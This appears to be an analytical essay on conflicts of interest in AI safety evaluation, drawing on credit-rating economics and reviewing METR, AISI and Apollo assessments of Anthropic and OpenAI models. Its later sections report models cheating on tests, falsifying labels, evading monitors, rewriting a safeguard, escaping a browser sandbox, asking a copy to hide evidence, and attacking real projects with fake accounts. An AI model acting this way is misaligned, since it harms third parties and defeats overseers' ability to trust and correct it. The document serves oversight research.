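In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee said it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than 1% of its revenue. He said this changed when auditors began using audits to meet senior managers and sell them software and management advice, which made each client worth much more. Income from other work therefore protects an auditor's honesty only if it comes from other clients. A large accounting firm that audits one AI developer would have far more to lose than a start-up that depends on that developer's fees, unless the firm also hoped to sell the developer its other services.

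Mathis and colleagues also report that the three main agencies gave their top rating to a growing proportion of subprime mortgage securities over eight years, other things being equal. This fits the model, but it does not show that the agencies were deliberately using up their reputations, since honest mistakes about house prices could have had the same effect.

### How much an honest evaluator reveals

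An evaluator can damage its reputation by issuing a false report, but it can report very little without being dishonest. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers who learn how good a product is and then choose what to tell buyers. Under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best to reveal only whether the product meets a minimum standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

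Suppose the value of products to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only the sellers know each product's value. The certifier passes every product and charges just under 0.5. Buyers pay 0.5 for a certified product because that is the average value. They assume an uncertified product is worthless, since the seller of a better one would have bought a certificate. Every seller therefore pays, and the certifier collects nearly all the value of the products without telling buyers which are better. If it published each product's exact value instead, its most profitable fee would be 0.25. Only sellers of the better half of products would pay this, so the certifier would earn an average of 0.125 across all sellers.

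This certifier has not lied, so there is no lie to expose. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that sellers also have no reason to bribe it, because it reveals almost nothing that a bribe could change. But when sellers can choose how much to invest in quality, a certificate gives them a reason to invest only if it reveals something.

Real certifiers often reveal little. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a household product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the expected consumption and cost.

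Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. If one certifier gives every product the same pass, a rival can attract the best sellers by offering to show how good their products are. This is more hopeful than the argument from the commons, in which each additional evaluator made leniency more tempting. The two accounts differ because Lizzeri assumes that buyers know what each certifier's certificate means, which is not true of buyers who see only a shared label.

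### What reputation needs, and how much of it AI has

Reputation can discipline evaluators only if people can see who issued each certification, failures come to light in time, readers read the reports, and there are rival evaluators to switch to.

METR and Apollo Research publish their AI evaluations under their own names, but Google DeepMind often does not name its outside testers. The largest developers are now hiring auditors under the White House accord, which does not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

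Failures that surface in time are much rarer, especially for the most serious risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%, nothing happens in 99 cases out of 100 and the report looks right. If the chance of exposure is at most 1%, an evaluator that could gain 1 million by inflating its report would need future profits worth over 100 million to stay honest. Reputation should work better for faults that users soon notice, such as a model that is easy to trick into breaking its rules.

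Credit ratings have a similar problem, because a default may come years later or not at all. Piccolo and Shapiro argue that financial markets partly solve it. Traders who research a borrower can profit by buying or selling insurance against its default, and the price of this insurance can reveal a bad rating before any default occurs. This gives the agency more reason to be accurate, though accurate ratings also leave traders fewer mistakes to profit from, which limits the effect somewhat. AI safety reports have no comparable market. A second evaluator can partly fill this role, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic's figure for research speed-up, but only if the developer gives it access.

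AI safety reports have some careful readers, such as insurers and regulators, but Desai thinks customers might mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Some readers may not care about accuracy if a rule requires them only to obtain a certificate.

Few groups can assess the most advanced AI models, so a developer has few other evaluators to switch to. But only six developers hire auditors under the accord, so losing one client could be serious for an evaluator. An evaluator that charges nothing could still lose its access to a developer's models, a risk that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes for researchers who probe models. The developer chooses the evaluator, and relying parties can only give a report less weight. This affects the developer's choice if the developer loses sales, insurance or approval as a result.

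New evaluators would help only if people were willing to trust them. Jeon and Lovo model an established rating agency facing a series of newcomers, and find that a rather incompetent agency can dominate the market without worrying about competition. This happens when investors and borrowers trust the agency to be sincere and agencies cannot charge more for a low rating than for a high one. Under these conditions, a good reputation may protect an evaluator even from better rivals.

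## The view that the cause is who chooses and pays the evaluator

Some economists and legal scholars blame leniency on the issuer-pays arrangement more than on any particular evaluator. Under this arrangement, a developer or borrower chooses its own evaluator and pays the fee, and it usually wants a favourable report. The people who rely on the certificates don't choose the evaluator, which weakens the expectation that reputation will move business from lenient evaluators to strict ones. If these scholars are right, closing a lenient evaluator will change little, because its replacement will have the same clients and need the same fees.

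Credit ratings are the standard example. Investors once paid for them, but borrowers have paid since the 1970s. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that profits at Moody's, one of the largest agencies, tripled between 2002 and 2006 as the market grew for complex securities built from mortgages and other loans. It also quotes an April 2007 email in which an agency analyst wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The agencies downgraded many of these securities from 2007 onwards. The downgrades suggest that the original ratings were too high, but not that the agencies lied, since borrowers can produce the same result by choosing the highest of several honest ratings.

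### Choosing the best of several honest reports

Suppose that several evaluators score the safety of the same model. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so any single score is right on average. A developer that commissions two scores and publishes only the higher one will overstate its model's safety by 0.56 on average. Publishing only the highest of three scores overstates it by 0.85, and the highest of five by 1.16.

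Selection also weakens a pass-or-fail certificate. Suppose half of all developers are safe, and every evaluator passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Developers that fail try another evaluator without disclosing the failure.

| Evaluators a developer will try | Average overstatement if it publishes the best score | Unsafe developers that get a certificate | Safe developers that get one | Chance that a certified developer is safe |
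|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 19% | 99% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 27% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 41% | nearly 100% | 71% |

All these evaluators are equally strict and none has done anything wrong, so dismissing one would not help. The extra evaluations do no harm in themselves either. If the developer published all three scores, readers could average them, and the typical error would fall from 1 to 0.58. If readers saw only the highest score but knew it was the best of three, they could subtract 0.85 from it.

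Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. Borrowers could shop around at little cost because an agency typically earned its fee only if the borrower had the rating published.

How much a developer can gain by shopping depends on how far the evaluators disagree:

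*average overstatement = m × σ × √(1 − r)*

Here *m* depends on the number of evaluators (0.56, 0.85 or 1.16), *σ* is the standard deviation of their errors, and *r* is the correlation between those errors. If the evaluators use similar methods and *r* is 0.75, the overstatement halves. If they always make the same error, the overstatement disappears, but then the second evaluator adds no information.

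In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning to explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Borrowers had been paying for ratings for some thirty years, and for most of that time upgrades had been more common than downgrades. Since the method of payment had not changed, it could not by itself explain a sudden upward bias. They argue that the bias arose because assets had become more complex. Honest agencies will give nearly the same rating to a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by shopping, but they will disagree much more about a security built from thousands of mortgages. In the formula, raising *σ* from 0.1 to 1 increases the overstatement from the best of three ratings from 0.085 to 0.85, even though the agencies are as honest as before. The explanation also requires naive investors, because those who allow for shopping will discount the rating.

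Judging the safety of an AI model is probably more like rating the mortgage security than the simple bond, because evaluators have few shared methods and can reasonably disagree about what a test result means. If Skreta and Veldkamp are right, shopping should distort judgements about deception or loss of control more than it distorts a routine audit of security controls.

A developer can also shop for a better result from a single evaluator by submitting several versions of its product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) mentions that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so luck would account for less than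 that.

The developer can also choose which system the evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues point out that leading developers run many systems at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and versions made for particular customers. An auditor may correctly find that the main public product is well controlled while a riskier system elsewhere in the company goes unexamined.

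Evidence from the financial crisis suggests that ratings shopping occurred but was not the whole explanation. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if their issuers had hidden worse ratings from other agencies. But more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, so their issuers had less opportunity to shop.

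### Adjusting the report to keep the client

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into slices of different risk. Top-rated slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If issuers had merely been hiding bad ratings, the single-rated slices should have done worse. Griffin and colleagues also found that agencies raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is catering, in which the agency changes its rating to suit the issuer, so the issuer doesn't need to hide anything.

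Bolton and colleagues' model shows when catering pays. Half of all investments in it are bad. An agency posts a fee, tests the investment imperfectly and shows the issuer its rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since nobody pays to publish a bad rating, the agency can earn a fee only by giving a good one. If it inflates a rating and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates the rating of an investment that has failed its test if

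*fee > e × p × R*

where *e* is the chance that the test was right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the value of the agency's future profits.

This is the honesty condition from the reputation argument, with the added detail that the gain comes from "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that many pension fund managers do this because their pay depends only slightly on how their investments perform. Other investors, such as hedge funds, understand the agency's conflict of interest and discount its ratings.

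An inflated rating is worth more to a seller when more investors trust it. In a simplified example, which is not from the paper, a product has 100 possible investors, and each will pay 50 for it without a rating, so the seller can earn 5,000. If it has a good rating, trusting investors will pay 90, but sceptical ones know that the agency passes everything and still won't pay more than 50. If 60 investors are trusting, the seller can charge 90, sell only to them and earn 5,400, so the inflated rating is worth up to 400. If 80 are trusting, the seller earns 7,200 and the rating is worth up to 2,200.

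Suppose the agency's test is right 90% of the time, bad products fail half the time, and the agency would lose 3,000 in future profits if exposed. Inflating the rating then carries a 45% chance of exposure, for an expected cost of 1,350. The agency will be honest when 60 buyers are trusting and inflate the rating when 80 are. In a boom, fewer bad products fail. If the chance of exposure falls to 10%, the expected cost is only 300, and inflating the rating is profitable even with 60 trusting buyers.

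The sceptical buyers protect themselves by staying out of the market, but this doesn't protect the trusting ones. A few careful readers may therefore not be enough to keep evaluators honest for everyone. An insurer that reads an AI audit closely may refuse to cover the developer, but the developer can still profit from the audit if enough customers read only its headline.

The model also predicts more inflation for large or regular clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, found that 12 firms had arranged 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. The market for auditing the most advanced AI has a handful of clients and may be even more concentrated.

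Bolton and colleagues find that two honest rating agencies can serve investors worse than one. A seller that gets a bad rating from one agency can hide it and publish a good rating from the other. If each agency is independently right 90% of the time, a bad investment has a 10% chance of a good rating from one agency and a 19% chance of at least one good rating from two. Sceptical investors assume that a missing second rating was bad, but trusting investors don't, so the seller may set a high price that only the trusting investors will pay.

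A single agency is not always better, because two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. A second agency can also make honesty more likely, because issuers will pay less for a second good rating than for a first. But each agency probably has less future profit to protect when it shares the market. In a version of the model where those future profits depend on later ratings, the condition for honesty is the same with one agency as with two, and the single agency always does better. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopolist.

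Lizzeri's more hopeful result about competition depends on buyers understanding what each certificate means. In Bolton and colleagues' model, too, shopping for ratings disappears if nobody takes them at face value. How many of those relying on an AI audit take it at face value may therefore matter more than how many auditors there are. These results are theoretical, but Bolton and colleagues also cite an empirical study, which found that corporate bond ratings became less accurate as Fitch, the third large agency, gained business.

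The strongest evidence in the model for blaming the arrangement is that investors get all the information the two agencies have when the issuer must buy ratings from both. The agencies are the same and the issuer still pays them, but neither agency needs to please the issuer, and the issuer can't hide a rating. Charging the fee in advance and publishing every rating would have a similar effect.

An agency paid the same fee in advance, whatever it finds, has no reason to inflate a rating, but it also has little reason to work carefully. In the extreme case, its test is no more informative than a coin toss, and issuers who foresee this won't hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to oversee the agencies' methods as well.

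Shopping may also be harder to stop than catering. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 European securities issued from 1998 to 2018, when the EU began to require two ratings for each one. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra yield when the agencies' ratings matched suspiciously well, but signs of shopping remained. An issuer that consults three agencies can still hide the worst rating. However, the study measures what investors seem to have believed, which the financial crisis may have changed as much as the rules did.

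### Selling a certificate that the rules require

In both accounts so far, a certificate sells because somebody believes it. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argues that a certificate can sell even if nobody believes it. Rating agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s while, in his view, their ratings became less and less informative. The agencies often downgraded borrowers only after the bad news was public. If they made their money by selling information, their business should have shrunk.

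His explanation is that regulators had made ratings compulsory in practice. Since the 1930s, American regulators had used ratings to decide, for example, which bonds a bank could hold. In 1975 the SEC created a category of approved agencies whose ratings counted for such purposes. A good rating from one of them became a "regulatory license", which gave a borrower access to markets whether or not the rating was informative to investors.

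Partnoy illustrates this with an imaginary meat grader called Upton Sinclair, Inc. At first, shoppers pay for Upton's grades because the grades save them from having to check the meat. If Upton starts passing bad meat, shoppers stop relying on it and its income falls. Then the government decides that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies, including Upton, may award the grade. Meat sellers now need Upton's approval even if shoppers think its grades are worthless. Upton can charge more because it has few rivals, and it can give Grade A to meat padded with fat and filler. It has to worry about its reputation with the government, but much less about its reputation with shoppers.

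The effect on incentives can be large. In the earlier example, an evaluator that stood to gain 1 million or lose 10 million stayed honest when the chance of exposure was above 10%. Suppose three-quarters of its future profits come from clients who need the certificate to comply with a rule. If the evaluator keeps its official approval after a scandal, it loses only 2.5 million, so the chance of exposure has to be above 40% for it to stay honest.

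This also explains how a useless certificate can survive. If the law requires a certificate, developers have to buy one, even from an evaluator that passes everybody. They may prefer a useless certificate to an informative one because it is easier to get. A stricter new evaluator can't win them over by being more accurate, and without official approval it can't sell the required certificate at all.

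Partnoy notes that American contracts for trading default risk relied on ratings, although market prices contained at least as much information. Similar contracts in Hong Kong used market measures. He takes this as a sign that Americans valued ratings for reasons other than their accuracy, though the traders could have differed for other reasons. In testimony to the US Senate, White (2009) likewise attributed the three big agencies' central role to more than 70 years of financial regulation. White also warned that detailed new rules for the agencies could protect them from competitors.

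The weak point in Partnoy's argument is his claim that ratings contained little information. Between 1900 and 1943, about 10% of the debt in Moody's top category defaulted, compared with over 40% of the debt it rated Ba, several grades lower. The legal scholar Claire Hill rejected the licence theory in 2004 and defended the agencies as good providers of information. Partnoy replies that ratings track defaults partly because agencies correct them late and partly because a downgrade itself hurts the borrower. But his explanation of the agencies' incentives holds even if ratings are informative, as long as clients would keep buying them if they became less accurate.

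Such rules are also hard to remove. In 2010 the US Congress ordered regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, found that reliance on ratings remained pervasive. The paper also warned policymakers in other fields about handing regulatory decisions to private companies.

He had already argued in 1999 that the theory applied wherever regulators write the verdicts of a fixed group of private raters into their rules. The White House accord on AI does not name approved auditors, so it does not create an Upton. But the developers that agreed to it need an external auditor even if their customers learn nothing from the audit, which creates some of the same demand.

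### The same worry about AI evaluators

The question came up in AI safety when there were hardly any evaluators to compete. In an online forum discussion, when METR was still a project called ARC Evals, one participant asked whether more evaluation teams would cause a "race to the bottom", with the most lenient teams winning the most business. The participant imagined that governments would forbid companies to train or release certain models without a certificate from an approved evaluator. This scenario combined catering with Partnoy's compulsory certificate, although the participants drew on neither literature.

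The same participant also described a more hopeful case, in which companies feared that a faulty model would damage their share price and so wanted evaluators who found faults. Teams would then compete to find more. Even so, the teams might concentrate on faults that are easy to find and neglect the rare ones that could cause a catastrophe. Someone suggested making the evaluator pay heavily for any fault it missed, but conceded that after the worst outcomes nobody would be around to collect the money.

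Others in the discussion thought the worry plausible but noticed that people in the field seemed confident it would not come true, because developers appeared to care about extreme risks, evaluators had good relations with them, and few other groups were interested in the work. One participant estimated about a 10% chance that a group with much weaker standards would displace the stricter ones. These were guesses, and the reasons for confidence have since weakened because large commercial firms have entered the field and good relations with developers now count against some evaluators.

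In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) applied this worry to those who train evaluators. They noted that two professional associations had already launched certificates for people who audit or govern AI, and expected more to follow. Programmes that compete for students have a reason to make their courses cheaper and quicker, which could lower the quality of auditors everywhere. A relying party would then learn little from an auditor's qualification, for the same reason that it learns little about a developer from a lenient certificate.

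Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. They also say that governments can, at a minimum, require an assessment without specifying its contents, which leaves industry some flexibility. Partnoy's argument is a reason for caution about this second proposal, because every developer would have to buy an assessment, but the assessment would not have to be informative.

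Later writers have described conflicts of interest that are specific to AI. Some companies sell training data to developers and also evaluate the resulting models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that such a company has a reason to design tests on which its clients' models do well. It suggests that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) mentions a stronger remedy, a compulsory audit by an external auditor the developer does not select.

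### What the developer's money pays for

The usual reply is that someone has to pay, and the assessed party has the best reason to. Once a report is public, people can use it without paying for it. If a report costs 1 million and is worth 5,000 to each of 1,000 customers, it is worth 5 million in total, but no customer would buy it alone. The developer can pay for it and recover the cost through its prices. Partnoy makes the same point about meat, where having sellers pay the grader partly solves the problem of shoppers using the grades for free.

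Developers also have far more money to offer than the evaluators' other supporters. Anthropic alone plans to invest many times what METR has recently raised. An evaluator also needs access to the developer's systems, no matter who pays. A developer that commissioned the work has some reason to cooperate, though it might cooperate less with an evaluator it expects to be critical.

Other payers have interests too. Even if investors pay for credit ratings, a fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds can benefit from a generous rating. A government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed. Donors to AI safety groups often have strong opinions about the technology, and an evaluator that wants their support might find it easier to report danger than safety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of ideological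 as well as industry capture in a field that depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

These replies are better reasons for letting the developer pay the evaluator than for letting it choose the evaluator. A developer could pay into a common fund, or pay a fixed fee to an evaluator that someone else had picked, and the money would still support the work. METR takes no fee but still depends on developers for access. Experiments in other industries have changed both who chooses and who pays, so it is hard to say how much each matters by itself.

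Some payers do want accurate evaluations. In 1901 a group of insurance companies set up Underwriters Laboratories to test appliances for hazards. Insurers lose money when they cover a dangerous product and lose business when they refuse a safe one. Companies that insure AI developers would have similar reasons to pay for accurate evaluations. But fires were common enough for insurers to learn which appliances caused them, while an insurer of catastrophic AI risk might collect premiums for years without finding out whether its evaluators were accurate.

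## How accurate AI developers' accounts of their own safety have been

All three views assume that some accounts of AI safety are too favourable. This is hard to establish for developers' accounts of their own safety, because nobody can yet compare many of them with what happened afterwards.

The evidence is therefore indirect. Outsiders can check whether a developer's data support its conclusion, or run their own tests on the same model. They can also check whether the developer's mistakes mostly make the model look safer. That pattern would suggest optimism, because honest mistakes should make a model look more dangerous about as often as they make it look safer.

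### One claim about research ability

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report concluded that the model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went through the argument step by step.

Most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were no longer much use because Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of the scale. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance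 was 40% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model's abilities lower. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

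Contacting only the people with worrying answers can bias a survey even if no one pressures them. Suppose eight of 16 employees believe a model has crossed a threshold and eight don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question. Two people wrongly say no and two wrongly say yes, so the survey still has eight "yes" answers. If the company then checks only those eight, it corrects the two wrong "yes" answers but not the two wrong "no" answers, and the final count drops to six.

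The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger protections, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees who had spent little time with the model could judge what it would do with better tools. A developer that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that standard tests limit how much computing power a model can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the model appears.

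Anthropic summarized the survey by writing that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. But one of the five employees it contacted in the follow-up never directly answered the question. A more accurate summary would have said that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR (2026) rated this a significant problem in its original review, and later published an updated review that assumed Anthropic would correct the sentence.

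Even a perfect survey would not have been enough. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for every other field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. A model might also greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Because the argument rested on the model's limited abilities, it included no safeguard to contain the model if the survey was wrong.

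METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but the company expressed more confidence than its published evidence justified.

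The wording, the coarse choice of answers, the selective follow-up and the miscounted response could all have made the model look safer. If each flaw had been equally likely to favour or hurt the developer, all four would favour it only one time in 16. However, all four come from a single survey, and METR was looking for reasons to doubt the result, so this is weak evidence of a general bias.

### METR's other reviews of Anthropic

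METR (2025) first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It again accepted the overall estimate but found several supporting claims weak. Its main objection concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

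METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is only slight reassurance about catastrophes, because a model with a 1% chance of causing one in a year would get through its first five weeks without one 99.9% of the time. METR also relied on the absence of dramatic new abilities, which is better evidence because users would probably notice such abilities sooner.

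In these reviews METR accepted Anthropic's estimates and objected mainly to the reasoning. Its objections went further for the August report, when it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But METR read each of Anthropic's arguments before giving its own estimate, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic also volunteered for the reviews, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to volunteer.

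### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests and in other people's

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. An aligned model does what people intend and respects the limits they set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims only that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The card's alignment tests compare Astra only with other OpenAI models, so they cannot show that it is the world's most aligned model.

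The system card includes results from outside testers as well as OpenAI's own. In every row below, a lower figure is better.

| Who ran the test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks on forbidden services during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Attempts to get around a warning during office work | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
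| Gray Swan | Success of hidden malicious instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Apollo Research | False data labels in simulated research | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI | Attacks on outside software projects during hacking exercises | no figure in the card | 12% |

OpenAI designed the first test after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The company took some of the hardest tasks from a set of hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It then planted a second piece of data in services outside the target. Sol attacked those services in more than half of its attempts, while Astra never did and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

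AISI's test simulated a hard hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked unrelated software projects, for example by writing malicious code for them or inventing people to deceive their developers. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody was harmed. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked unrelated projects in only 2 of 500 runs.

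On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking, but the results are compatible because a model can become more careful in one situation and less careful in another. OpenAI had planted two particular services, while AISI's simulation offered a whole internet of possible targets. The description "better aligned" was optimistic because it generalized from particular tests. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that seeing no attacks in its test did not prove Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, and it expanded this discussion six days after the launch. AISI also found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

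The design of some other comparisons in the card favours a new model. OpenAI tested how well Astra refused dangerous requests with prompts that other programs had written to defeat its earlier models. It built another test around conversations that existing models had handled badly. If two equally safe models each fail on their own random 10% of prompts, and the developer keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one 90%.

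OpenAI said it expected lower scores from the older models for this reason. Half of its prompts came from a program it had not used to produce Astra's training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage over older models. Gray Swan's result is more reassuring, because the company used attacks from its own public contests and still found a large improvement.

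In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo's figures seem to be the best support for OpenAI's claim, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It reached this conclusion because it had only three days and because, across its tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. A lenient evaluator could have reported the low rates without this caveat.

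When METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June, it wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then showed fewer faults, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed it to.

None of this shows that Astra hides misbehaviour of its own accord. OpenAI tried to rule out the possibility that Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, by excluding the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned one. In the remaining tasks, Astra still had 57% fewer instances of serious misbehaviour than Sol. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, so this result does not establish how much of the improvement is real.

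### Bad news that developers published

Much of the evidence against OpenAI's headline claim comes from OpenAI itself. The company published AISI's findings and Apollo's warning, and stated in the card's opening summary that its ability to monitor Astra had declined. It reported that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. It also gave examples of serious misbehaviour, including one in which Astra rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed software from going live so that the safeguard allowed an exception.

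OpenAI also announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, which required extra safeguards even for use inside the company. In explaining that decision, OpenAI described how the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. This admission is weaker evidence of candour than the one about monitoring, because reporting a frightening result also advertises a powerful model, while a developer gains nothing commercially by reporting that its model has become harder to supervise.

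OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company involving Sol, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this behaviour. But it warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

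### Differences that come from method

METR's evaluation of Sol also shows how far honest measurements can differ. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
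|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

A developer could defend any of these three figures, and would benefit from citing the highest in an advertisement and the lowest in a risk report. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, and fixing a rule in advance at least stops an evaluator from picking the most convenient figure afterwards. METR still considered none of the three a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on scores from OpenAI, so that conclusion depended in part on the developer's own account.

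Even two outside evaluators may define cheating differently. METR found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, and that Sol's rate was 12.6%. AISI counted any action that was explicitly forbidden or outside the task's scope, a slightly different definition from METR's. If a developer reported a lower rate than an outside evaluator did, that would therefore not prove the developer had been optimistic.

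Developers also change their measures from one model to the next. OpenAI tracked 11 categories of misbehaviour for Astra, up from 6. It dropped some older tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale. It also renamed one measure, removed a chart comparing that measure with earlier results, and later corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. Each change may be reasonable, and OpenAI recorded its later corrections in a dated public log. But the changes make it harder for readers to compare models on the same measure, and a developer that wanted to hide a decline could make similar changes.

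### Accounts of the 2026 incidents

During several tests in 2026, models acted on real computer systems outside the test environment. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. It had used AI agents for the search so that it could disclose quickly, and the agents missed some records. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR and then found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

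Anthropic next scanned 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other incident as serious. The first count was too low, an error that favoured Anthropic. The company found the error because it was preparing for an outside review, before the reviewers had examined anything, and published the correction itself.

AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had an incident of its own from 25 to 28 July, when models it was testing acted against real people and organisations. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

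AISI was not a neutral outsider in this incident, because it had run the tests and so had a reason to blame the models. The developers had a reason to blame the tests, but both sides admitted faults. Cyber Daily reports that AISI acknowledged setting up the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

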